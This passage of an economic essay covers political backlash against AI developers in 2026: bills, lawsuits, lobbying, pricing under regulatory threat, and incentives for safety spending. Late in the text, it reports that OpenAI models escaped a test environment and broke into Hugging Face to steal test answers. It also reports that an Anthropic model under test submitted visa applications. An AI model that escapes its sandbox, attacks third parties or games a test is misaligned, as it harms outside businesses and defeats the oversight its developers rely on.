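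The political centre seems to have moved within a few months towards letting states set stricter rules. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A developer could therefore have a federal licence and still face tighter limits in California or New York.

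These bills mostly concern dangerous models, and a regulator could approve every safe model that automates office work. The main exception is the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how quickly capabilities grow, or the computing and other inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a ban could delay the models needed for transformative deployment. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

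In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much broader limit, a bill that would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Even this bill would let companies use less capable systems, which might still replace a great many workers.

On 12 November nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Judges would probably hesitate to halt an industry under a general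 consumer law, since they refused to break up Google even after finding that it had broken the law.

### Limits that developers might accept

Some pressure for limits comes from inside the companies. The Office of Rep. Whitesides reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

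An agreed limit needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, and developers can calculate it with little compute.

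Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. That can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could build more capable systems and still stay under the limit.

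The objection seems serious, though it applies more to perplexity as the measure than to the idea of a limit. Tests might replace perplexity, although developers can train models to do well on those too. The companies would probably also need government approval, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products could break antitrust law.

### Does competition with China rule out lasting limits?

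Opponents of restrictions often argue that the United States can't hold AI back for long, because China would overtake it. Carvalho also expects geopolitical rivalry and the need for economic growth to make policymakers favour AI companies. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model (*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, 2002), outside threats reduce a ruling elite's incentive to block a technology. Their best example is Russia, where the tsars began to encourage industry after defeat in the Crimean War showed how vulnerable a backward country was.

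Russia's rulers opposed industrial development for about 30 years, until a military defeat changed their minds. The threat of a rival may shorten political resistance to a technology without preventing it. Rivalry did little for civilian nuclear power in the United States, which stopped ordering reactors during the Cold War while the Soviet Union went on building them. It did protect the military uses, and the United States never stopped building nuclear submarines and weapons.

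AI is harder to divide this way, since the same model can write software for a bank or an army, and sales to businesses help pay for the next model. The argument from China is therefore strongest against limits on how capable American models may become, and much weaker against rules on where people may use them. Continuing to require doctors to sign prescriptions would hardly reduce the United States' technical lead, though it might slow economic growth.

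The argument also assumes that China would not accept limits of its own. The July statement called for an international effort partly because a limit on both countries removes the fear of falling behind. Each government would need a way to check that the other was complying, which may be difficult when a model fits on a few disks. National security can also justify tighter control at home, as it did with the review of GPT-5.6.

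### Could a shared tax win people over?

If people oppose AI because they expect to lose from it, a government could tax the winners and pay the losers. The table shows an invented community of 100 households where widespread AI use creates a net gain of $227,500 a year. A 50% tax on the owners' gains raises $200,000.

| | No tax | Tax paid out equally | Tax paid to displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
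| 40 households of displaced workers | −$5,000 each | −$3,000 each | No change |
| 55 other households | +$500 each | +$2,500 each | +$500 each |
| 5 households of owners | +$80,000 each | +$42,000 each | +$40,000 each |

An equal payment would please the 55 households most, but each displaced worker would still lose $3,000 a year and have good reason to oppose AI. Sanders's proposed public fund is closest to an equal payment. Representative Greg Casar's tax, which would pay for jobs, is closer to the last column. Such a tax might turn enough opponents into supporters to make deployment possible, and the owners would still keep half of a very large gain.

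But the displaced workers must believe that the payments will continue. If they think there is a 50% chance that a later government will cancel the payments, a promise of $5,000 a year is worth only $2,500 to them. They would need a promise of $10,000 to expect to break even. Paying that to 40 households would cost $400,000, which is everything the owners gain.

Workers have some reason to doubt promises of compensation. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that powerful groups block new technology because nobody can make a binding promise to compensate them once they have lost their power. Comin and Hobijn note that a deal in which a new producer compensates the old one would benefit society but be hard to enforce. Carvalho argues that employers and governments have supported schools and welfare partly because they needed a productive population, so if machines did the work, elites would have no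 reason to fund a basic income.

Displaced workers would still be able to vote, unlike the Luddites. In Germany, landowners kept enough political influence to win tariffs on their crops after the 1870s, and they tolerated industry. The danger is greatest if AI also weakens democratic control, because workers would then lose both their wages and the means of enforcing any promise to compensate them.

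The design of the payment would affect how much people trusted it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and since 2016 politicians have repeatedly paid less than the traditional formula would give. Sanders's fund would have a similar weakness, because Congress would decide how much to pay out each year. Congress would find it harder to take back shares that people held in their own names.

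## How developers respond to the threat with prices, lobbying and concessions

While Congress debates whether to tax AI developers or restrict their models, a developer can lower its prices, offer the public a share of its gains or help elect friendlier candidates. Companies in other industries have done all three, and economists have measured some of the results. But a company that expects to lose its profits later also has a reason to collect as much as it can now.

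### Why a monopolist might charge less than it could

Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, modelled a monopolist that faces a group of legislators. Any one of them can propose a bill to regulate the firm, at a cost $K$ in time and effort. Regulation would bring a public gain $B$, which every legislator values, so each hopes that someone else will do the work. Each therefore proposes a bill only with some probability. Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, gives the chance that at least one of $N$ legislators does so as

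$$L = 1 - \left(\frac{K}{B}\right)^{N/(N-1)}.$$

If a bill takes more effort ($K$) than it is worth ($B$), nobody proposes one, and the chance of a bill, $L$, is zero. In a legislature as large as Congress, the exponent on $K/B$ is almost 1, so $L$ is about $1 - K/B$. The firm can reduce $L$ by charging less, because a lower price reduces the benefit of regulation.

Suppose the monopolist in Peltzman's theory sells $100 - p$ units at price $p$ and each unit costs it 20. Its profit is highest at a price of 60. If a regulator permanently forced the price down to 20, customers would gain 2,400 a year and the firm would lose its entire annual profit of 1,600. The net gain would be 800 a year, or 8,000 in present value at a 10% discount rate. If a bill costs a legislator the equivalent of 4,000, the chance of regulation is 50% each year.

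| Price | Yearly profit | Public gain from regulation | Yearly chance of regulation | Value of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 50% | 2,667 |
| 54 | 1,564 | 5,780 | 31% | 3,834 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 11% | 7,105 |
| 48 | 1,456 | 3,920 | 0% | 14,560 |

At a price of 48, the firm gives up 9% of its yearly profit but is worth more than five times as much. Politics has cut the price by a fifth even though legislators pass no law. Counting only the laws a backlash produces would therefore understate its cost.

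Glazer and McMillan assumed that legislators know the firm's costs. Saglam dropped that assumption and simulated 100,000 combinations of costs, demand and legislators' priorities. The firm threatened with regulation always charged less than the monopoly price. The least efficient firms sometimes charged less than the regulator would have allowed.

### What oil companies, banks and drug makers did

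Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, compared the fuel oil prices of the major American oil companies with those of less visible suppliers during the 1979 oil crisis. When television news covered the crisis more heavily, the major companies showed more restraint in pricing home heating oil, which voters buy, but not residual fuel oil, the heavy grade that power stations burn. Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1990), in *Regulation via Threats*, found similar restraint on diesel, and less restraint when the government was busy with other issues or when trouble in the Middle East gave the companies an excuse to raise prices.

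Television may have covered oil more because prices were rising, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. A threat to credit card companies in 1991 is a cleaner test, because almost nobody saw it coming. On 11 November President George H. W. Bush said he wanted card rates to fall. Within two days the Senate voted 74–19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest issuers were charging 19.8%. Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, found that shares of the largest issuers fell 10.6% over eleven trading days while the market fell 3.9%. Cards made up only about a tenth of most of these banks' assets, so a drop that large implies that investors expected a severe loss on the card business.

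The House never passed the cap, and the threat had faded by April 1992, but rates still fell. The average card rate was about 0.6 percentage points lower than expected from its earlier pattern a year after the threat, and about 2.1 points lower after three years. The 20 largest issuers, which politicians had singled out, may have cut their rates by a full point more than smaller ones. Stango doesn't credit politics with the whole fall, because AT&T and other new competitors had entered the market and banks had become better at judging which borrowers were risky.

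Share prices help separate the two causes. Stango could measure the effects of three rate cuts that issuers announced while the threat lasted. The announcing bank's shares rose about 11% more than expected over the following five days, and its rivals' shares rose around 4–6%. Thirteen cuts at other times had no clear effect, and rivals' shares tended to slip. A competitor's price cut is normally bad news, so investors apparently thought these three protected the whole industry. Three announcements are a small sample, though I wouldn't expect any other obvious cause to produce the same pattern.

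If one company's restraint also protects its rivals, each would prefer that another company hold back instead. Drug makers faced this problem in 1993, when the Clinton administration was considering price controls and pharmaceutical shares had fallen more than 40% relative to the market in a year. Their trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a joint limit on price rises, and the department refused. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, examined 106 leading drugs and found that 82 of the 162 list-price changes in the six months to October 1993 were almost exactly 4.2%. Signs of coordination were much weaker in the discounted prices that buyers actually paid for antibiotics, which were less visible to politicians than list prices.

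Companies can also make their profits look smaller. Managers have some freedom over when to record an expected loss, or how quickly to write off a machine. Cahan (1992), in *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals*, studied 48 firms that the American government investigated for monopoly offences between 1970 and 1983, and found that managers used this freedom to report lower earnings in the years under investigation. They had reason to, because the antitrust agencies had relied on accounting profits as evidence of monopoly. Makar and Alam (1998), in *Earnings Management and Antitrust Investigations*, found that firms under merger investigation did the same. This costs owners little, since it mostly moves profit from one year to another, but it makes reported profit a poor guide to what a threatened firm earns.

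AI developers have so far had a motive to look profitable, because they need investors' money. Anthropic, for instance, highlighted an adjusted profit beside its official loss in its prospectus. A developer that no longer needed to sell shares and was fighting an antitrust case might prefer to emphasize the loss.

### Free access, grid costs and public stakes

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so in Glazer and McMillan's terms, OpenAI charges a price of zero to the group with the most votes and earns its money from businesses and subscribers. But free access would make commercial sense even without a political threat, because it attracts future subscribers and an audience for advertisements, which OpenAI began testing in early 2026. Free access may protect developers from a backlash, but it is weak evidence that they fear one.

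Promises about electricity address public anger more directly. In early 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that their data centres would not raise other customers' power bills. For the data centre in the earlier example, which needs $1 billion of new lines, paying the whole cost instead of 38% would add $68 million a year, or about 1% of the $6 billion cost of chips and other equipment. That is cheap if it prevents a permit from being refused. But judging by the local ballot measures that November, the promises didn't work very well. Perhaps voters didn't believe them, or cared more about water, noise and farmland.

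OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings. The proposal did not specify who would pay into the fund, so it committed OpenAI to very little. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that the company had also discussed giving the federal government 5% of its shares. Kalash thinks a small stake could serve as "political insurance" because it may cost less than punitive regulation or a break-up.

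Giving up a 5% stake as insurance costs the other owners 5% of the company for certain. The levy Sanders proposes, half the shares, would cost them 50%, so giving up the stake is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the levy by at least about ten percentage points. Investors seem to think that chance is already far below 10%, so the stake makes little sense as protection against the levy alone. It could still be worthwhile if it also made permits, government contracts or approval to release a model more likely. Kalash worries that a stake would buy such favours, and proposes putting it in a passive fund, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

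Founders can give away their shares without changing what the company earns. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and that the company's share structure lets them do so without losing voting control. The pledges cost other shareholders nothing, and the founders choose who benefits. They may also soften the founders' resistance to taxes. A founder who will keep 20% of a fortune personally loses only $20 of every $100 taken in tax, but may still think their charities would spend the other $80 better than Congress would.

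### Money in the 2026 elections

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on registered federal lobbying in 2025. In the 2026 elections, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates.

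The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result didn't change the district's position on the issue much. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super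 PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

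Spending on safe seats doesn't change who wins, but it may earn the winner's goodwill. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same tactic in the cryptocurrency industry, whose main spending network won all 74 races where it backed the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts crypto and AI money together and reports that it backed the loser in nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. Crypto supplied about two-thirds of the combined $250 million, so that record is weaker evidence about AI spending. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, spent $446 million on the midterms, according to the hostile newsletter article *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026), but much of it probably had little to do with AI.

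Democrats gained almost everywhere, so the losses don't prove that AI money repelled voters, but they suggest it couldn't save candidates in a bad year. Leading the Future also seems further from its main goal, since none of the three leading AI bills in Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

Even so, $79 million was a small sum for the companies. A law that cut the value of a $1.5 trillion developer by 10% would cost its owners $150 billion. Lowering the chance of that law by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $150 million, almost twice what both networks spent on all 68 seats. Developers will probably spend more in 2028, unless they conclude that the spending makes voters angrier.

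### Sharing, insurance or influence

Some of this conduct may be a real attempt to share the gains from AI. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, when hardly any politician was threatening it, so fear of a backlash probably wasn't the reason. It dropped the cap in 2025, once the cap had become expensive. I think generosity lasts better when the giver can't take it back. A founder's pledge to donate shares is stronger evidence of generosity than a proposed fund with no money in it, and a completed donation would be stronger still.

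The promises about power bills look more like insurance against backlash. Companies made them after people became angry, they addressed the complaint that most threatened the companies' permits, and they cost little. If that is the motive, we should expect companies to offer more as the threat grows and less as it recedes.

The election spending looks more like an attempt to choose the rules than like either of those motives. AT&T under Vail similarly welcomed state regulators, hoping they would keep rivals out. A single national rulebook would spare Leading the Future's donors from dealing with 50 state governments and meeting the strictest state's rules. Anthropic's support for tougher rules could be self-interested too. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, Anthropic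 could easily afford them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on them.

That objection is weaker where the rules exempt small companies, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does for its strictest duties. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, which would also fall first on the companies with the most advanced models. Self-interest would be a poor explanation if Anthropic supported such rules even when they delayed its own best model. Sacks's accusation would look stronger if the company supported only rules it already met.

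### The incentive to hurry

In the example above, the monopolist held its price down because it expected many years of profit. If a rival will instead wipe out that profit after one year, the monopolist should charge 60 and collect 1,600, because it will have no later profit for a regulator to take. With a two-year lead, the lower price is again more profitable. Charging 48 earns about 2,780 in present value, while charging 60 earns about 2,330 because it carries a 50% chance of regulation before the second year.

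For restraint to be worthwhile, it also has to change the outcome. If Congress will impose a limit whatever the firm does, the firm that charges 48 loses 144 a year without preventing the limit. Stango notes that in Glazer and McMillan's theory a greater threat can even raise prices, if the firm's own price now has less influence on what legislators do. An unconditional limit, such as a tax on every developer, could therefore make developers less cautious while they wait for it.

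In theory, drug makers with many years left on their patents should have made greater sacrifices, because they had more future profit to protect. Ellison and Wolfram found mixed evidence for this. These companies increased their political donations more than others did, but they were no more likely to join in the 4.2% price rises.

AI developers have several reasons to expand quickly. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months, and Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars on computing contracts that it can't cancel. A developer might also try to become indispensable before politicians act, by putting its models into as many offices, hospitals and military systems as possible. Uber took a similar approach in the taxi market. When New York's mayor proposed to limit the number of its cars in 2015, the company used its app to show customers how long they would have to wait under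 the limit, and the city dropped the plan. The city passed a limit three years later, after Uber had grown much larger, so growing quickly delayed the limit but didn't prevent it.

Owners can also hurry by selling shares before the bad news comes. Investors who sold shares in Britain's privatised utilities early escaped the windfall tax of 1997. Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 is only weak evidence of this motive, because companies sell new shares mainly to raise money, and Anthropic's founders and early investors still own most of theirs. Large sales by those insiders, especially soon after bad political news, would be stronger evidence.

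Comparing states where the governor's party changed in the November elections with similar states where it didn't would improve an event study of those elections, and could also test whether threatened developers show restraint or speed up. If they showed restraint, they should have offered better terms in the states that changed, such as larger payments for the grid. If they sped up, they should have rushed to file permit applications and start construction there before the new governors took office in January. A pause in construction would fit neither response and would suggest that they expected to earn less in those states.

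Prices could provide a second test of whether developers are holding back for political reasons. If they are, they should treat households better than businesses whenever AI dominates the news, as the oil companies did with heating oil. A developer in a hurry would do more to lock in its business customers, with long contracts and products that are hard to leave. A falling price alone would not be evidence of restraint, because competition is pushing down the price of AI in general.

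## Whether the threat of backlash raises spending on safety

A developer can try to calm an angry public with cheaper electricity or a public fund, and it can also try to prevent the accidents that would anger people. Prevention takes testing, monitoring and security, which cost money and can delay a model's release. The threat of a backlash gives owners a reason to pay for them only if careful conduct makes a political reaction less likely.

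### When safety spending pays

Suppose a firm worth 100 can cut the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5% by spending 2 on safety. The table shows how much the spending saves its owners under three assumptions about politics.

| | Owners' loss from an accident | Expected saving (5% of the loss) | Worth spending 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No political reaction | 20 | 1 | No |
| After an accident, politicians take half the firm's value | 20 + 50 = 70 | 3.5 | Yes |
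| The same, but an unconditional limit has already taken 70% of the value | 20 + 15 = 35 | 1.75 | No |

The conditional threat makes the spending worthwhile because it gives the firm much more to lose from an accident. An unconditional limit can remove this incentive, since a firm that has already lost 70 has only 30 left for politicians to halve. Only a severe limit does this, because owners would still spend the 2 if the limit left them with more than 40.

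The last row assumes that the limit changes neither the 2 spent on safety nor the 20 lost in an accident. A tax on revenue comes close to this, because a firm can't deduct its safety costs from it. Under a 70% tax on profit, by contrast, a firm that could deduct both sums would still spend the money on safety, because doing so would cost its owners 0.6 after tax and save them 1.05. Sanders's levy on shares would have a similar effect, because the Treasury would bear half the cost of safety and half the cost of an accident. Regulation like Bell's might even raise safety spending, since the company could pass the cost on to its customers.

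The conditional threat also has to be credible. If owners think there is less than a 40% chance that politicians would respond to an accident by taking half the firm, spending on safety stops being worthwhile. The threat gives owners a reason to hide accidents, because hiding one lowers that chance.

### When one firm's accident hurts the others

Voters may not distinguish between developers. Suppose there are five firms like the one above, and an accident at any of them leads politicians to take half the value of all five. A safety measure that costs one firm 6 and cuts its accident risk by 5 percentage points saves that firm 3.5 and each of the other four 2.5, or 13.5 in total. The firm's owners won't pay for it, because they count only their own saving.

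Carelessness can also spread among firms that share a reputation. Suppose there are ten such firms and the limit can come only once. If the other nine are careless, there is a 61% chance that one of them will trigger the limit, and spending 2 on safety saves a firm only 1.97. If the other nine are careful, the chance is 37% and the same spending saves 2.58. So a firm has reason to be careful only if it expects the others to be.

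American nuclear utilities faced this problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They had already stopped ordering reactors, but another accident anywhere could have closed the dozens they still had. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose history Joseph Rees tells in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute sends teams of inspectors, some borrowed from other utilities, to every plant about once every two years. It grades each plant and shows the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting.

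The institute could also put pressure on a utility that ignored it. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years, and it told the owner's board that senior management was to blame. The chief executive soon left. Poor grades from the institute can raise a utility's insurance premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to help pay for a large accident at any other reactor, up to $63 million per reactor under a 1988 amendment.

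The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002. Not all of this improvement was due to the institute, because the regulator also tightened its rules and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption. Every utility with a reactor belonged to the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

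The chemical industry's programme was weaker. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1988 the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care. Members promised to follow 106 management practices, but they assessed their own progress and the association did not expel those that fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and found that members did not reduce their toxic emissions faster than other companies, and may have done so more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme.

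Both industries had suffered a disaster and feared new laws. The main difference seems to be that nuclear utilities let others inspect them and faced consequences for doing badly. They were also few, and already had a strong regulator that the institute could rely on.

### Insurance for frontier AI

Insurers could play a similar role. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm, given that an insured company has less reason to be careful. Insurers can offset this by charging risky customers more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. But they can fail if they underprice risk to win customers or accept superficial compliance.

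Insurance helps most when a company can't pay for the harm it might do. Suppose the firm worth 100 could have an accident that costs other people 400. Without insurance, its owners can lose at most 100, so cutting the risk from 10% to 5% saves them at most 5 on average. If the law required full cover and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the same precaution would cut the premium from 40 to 20. This only works if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen.

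Trout gives several reasons to expect AI developers to take too little care, including shared reputation, overconfident founders and safety research that also helps rivals who didn't pay for it. Trout recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one mutual insurer jointly owned by a few major developers. Like the nuclear arrangement, this would give each developer a financial stake in the others' conduct. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form unless governments require it.

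Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research. A larger problem is that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its share filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For the nuclear industry, part of the solution was a legal cap on liability, which leaves the public or the government to bear any losses above the cap. An insurer also wouldn't normally compensate owners for a new law or tax, so insurance would supplement the political threat rather than replace it.

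### Racing for a smaller prize

The example of a single firm leaves out rivals. In a race, skipping safety work can help a developer release a model first. Let $V$ be the value of winning, $a$ the increase in the chance of winning from skipping the work, and $b$ the increase in the chance of an accident. An accident costs the firm $F$ directly and leads politicians to take a share $c$ of $V$. If the work costs $s$, the firm skips it when

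$$s + aV > b\,(F + cV).$$

For simplicity, this treats the whole prize as something an accident puts at risk.

Suppose that $s = 2$, $F = 50$ and $c = 1/2$, and that skipping the safety work adds 10 percentage points to both the chance of winning and the chance of an accident. If the prize is 100, skipping gains the firm 12 and costs it 10, so it skips. If an unconditional limit cuts the prize to 30, skipping gains 5 and costs 6.5, so the smaller prize leads the firm to do the work.

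This is the opposite of the result for the single firm, which had nothing to gain by hurrying. A limit reduces both the reward for speed and the value that careful conduct protects, and the reward matters more when $a$ is larger than $bc$. An unconditional limit is therefore more likely to help safety in a close race. Since several developers were competing closely in 2026, $a$ may well have been larger than $bc$ for them.

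But a limit on how much value developers can capture might not weaken the incentive that drives the race. Trout describes the competition for market share as existential, meaning that a developer that falls behind may fail. Anthropic, for example, can't cancel most of its computing contracts. A 70% tax on its profits would leave those bills unchanged, and a company close to failure has little to lose by taking risks. A limit in one country would also do little to slow developers elsewhere. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race may be incompatible with safety.

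Developers could spend more on safety without falling behind if they took the computing power from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline version, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These probabilities are within one percentage point of those under the best rule tested that also slowed capability research.

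Nobody knows how quickly safety research produces benefits, and the percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about it. The developer would also lose revenue, about $2 for each $1 of computing power at Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter of 2026. In Gan's model, a regulator decides how much service customers should lose. Without one, a developer that cut service alone would lose customers to rivals.

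### What developers spend

Developers publish little about their safety budgets. One of the few figures comes from Anthropic. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI systems doing research largely by themselves used about 12%.

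The 6% excludes computing used to serve customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, published by the research group Epoch AI. Even if research had used all of it, 6% would be about $0.6 billion a quarter, or $2.4 billion a year. The true sum is probably much lower, though salaries would add to it.

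The $2.4 billion a year is about 0.16% of the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued the company in November. If an accident would lead politicians to take half of that value, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an accident by about a third of a percentage point. So a developer that took the threat seriously might be expected to spend more, unless it lacked researchers who could use the computing power or thought such a severe reaction very unlikely.

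Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together. Mowshowitz similarly interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This is what the racing example would predict, though a company could also use its rivals as an excuse not to slow down.

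Companies may also fail to keep their promises about safety budgets. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after the team's two leaders left. Former staff said the team had received far less computing power than promised.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

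In July 2026, some of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking and carried out tens of thousands of actions, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

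OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also put more computing power into understanding how its models reason. The new monitoring increases the computing needed for the same work by about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Anthropic saw no need for its own pause.

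An overhead of 20% is a large cost for a company that was losing $10.9 billion a quarter, and OpenAI accepted it even though Congress had passed no law. It is hard to tell whether fear of politicians was the reason. OpenAI said the measures were part of tighter standards for more capable models, not simply a reaction to the break-in. After its models attacked another business, OpenAI would also need better monitoring to reassure customers and to defend itself in court, where it already faces a class-action lawsuit over the incident.

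Months before the break-in, however, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models and managers ignored them, according to a New York Times report that Duball summarises in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Politicians were already debating how to regulate AI. Either the threat of backlash was too vague to change what managers did, or they thought an accident was unlikely. In both cases, the break-in seems to have had more effect than the earlier fear of an accident.

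### The White House accord

The government's main response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, give oversight staff enough authority, hire outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review progress.

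Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contained no means of enforcement. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start, and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In early December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

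| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic company standards for those controls into force and, if possible, have the board's independent committee meet to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The table below compares the accord with the two older programmes.

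| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in its first decade | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company | The institute and staff from other utilities | The company itself | An auditor that the company hires |
| Who reviews the results | All the utilities' chief executives | The trade association | A committee of the company's own board |
| What a bad result costs | Higher premiums, pressure from other utilities | Almost nothing | Nothing specified |

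An outside auditor makes the accord stronger on paper than Responsible Care was. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and rivals don't see the results, so they can't press a careless company to improve. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which is closer to the nuclear model. If the other signatories did the same and shared the results, they would have a way to manage their shared reputation.

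The administration has shown some willingness to react to particular incidents. In October its AI task force told developers to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. It did so after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This is a conditional threat, but it doesn't specify a penalty. The duty to report is still useful, because politicians can react only to accidents they hear about.

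### When caution brings punishment

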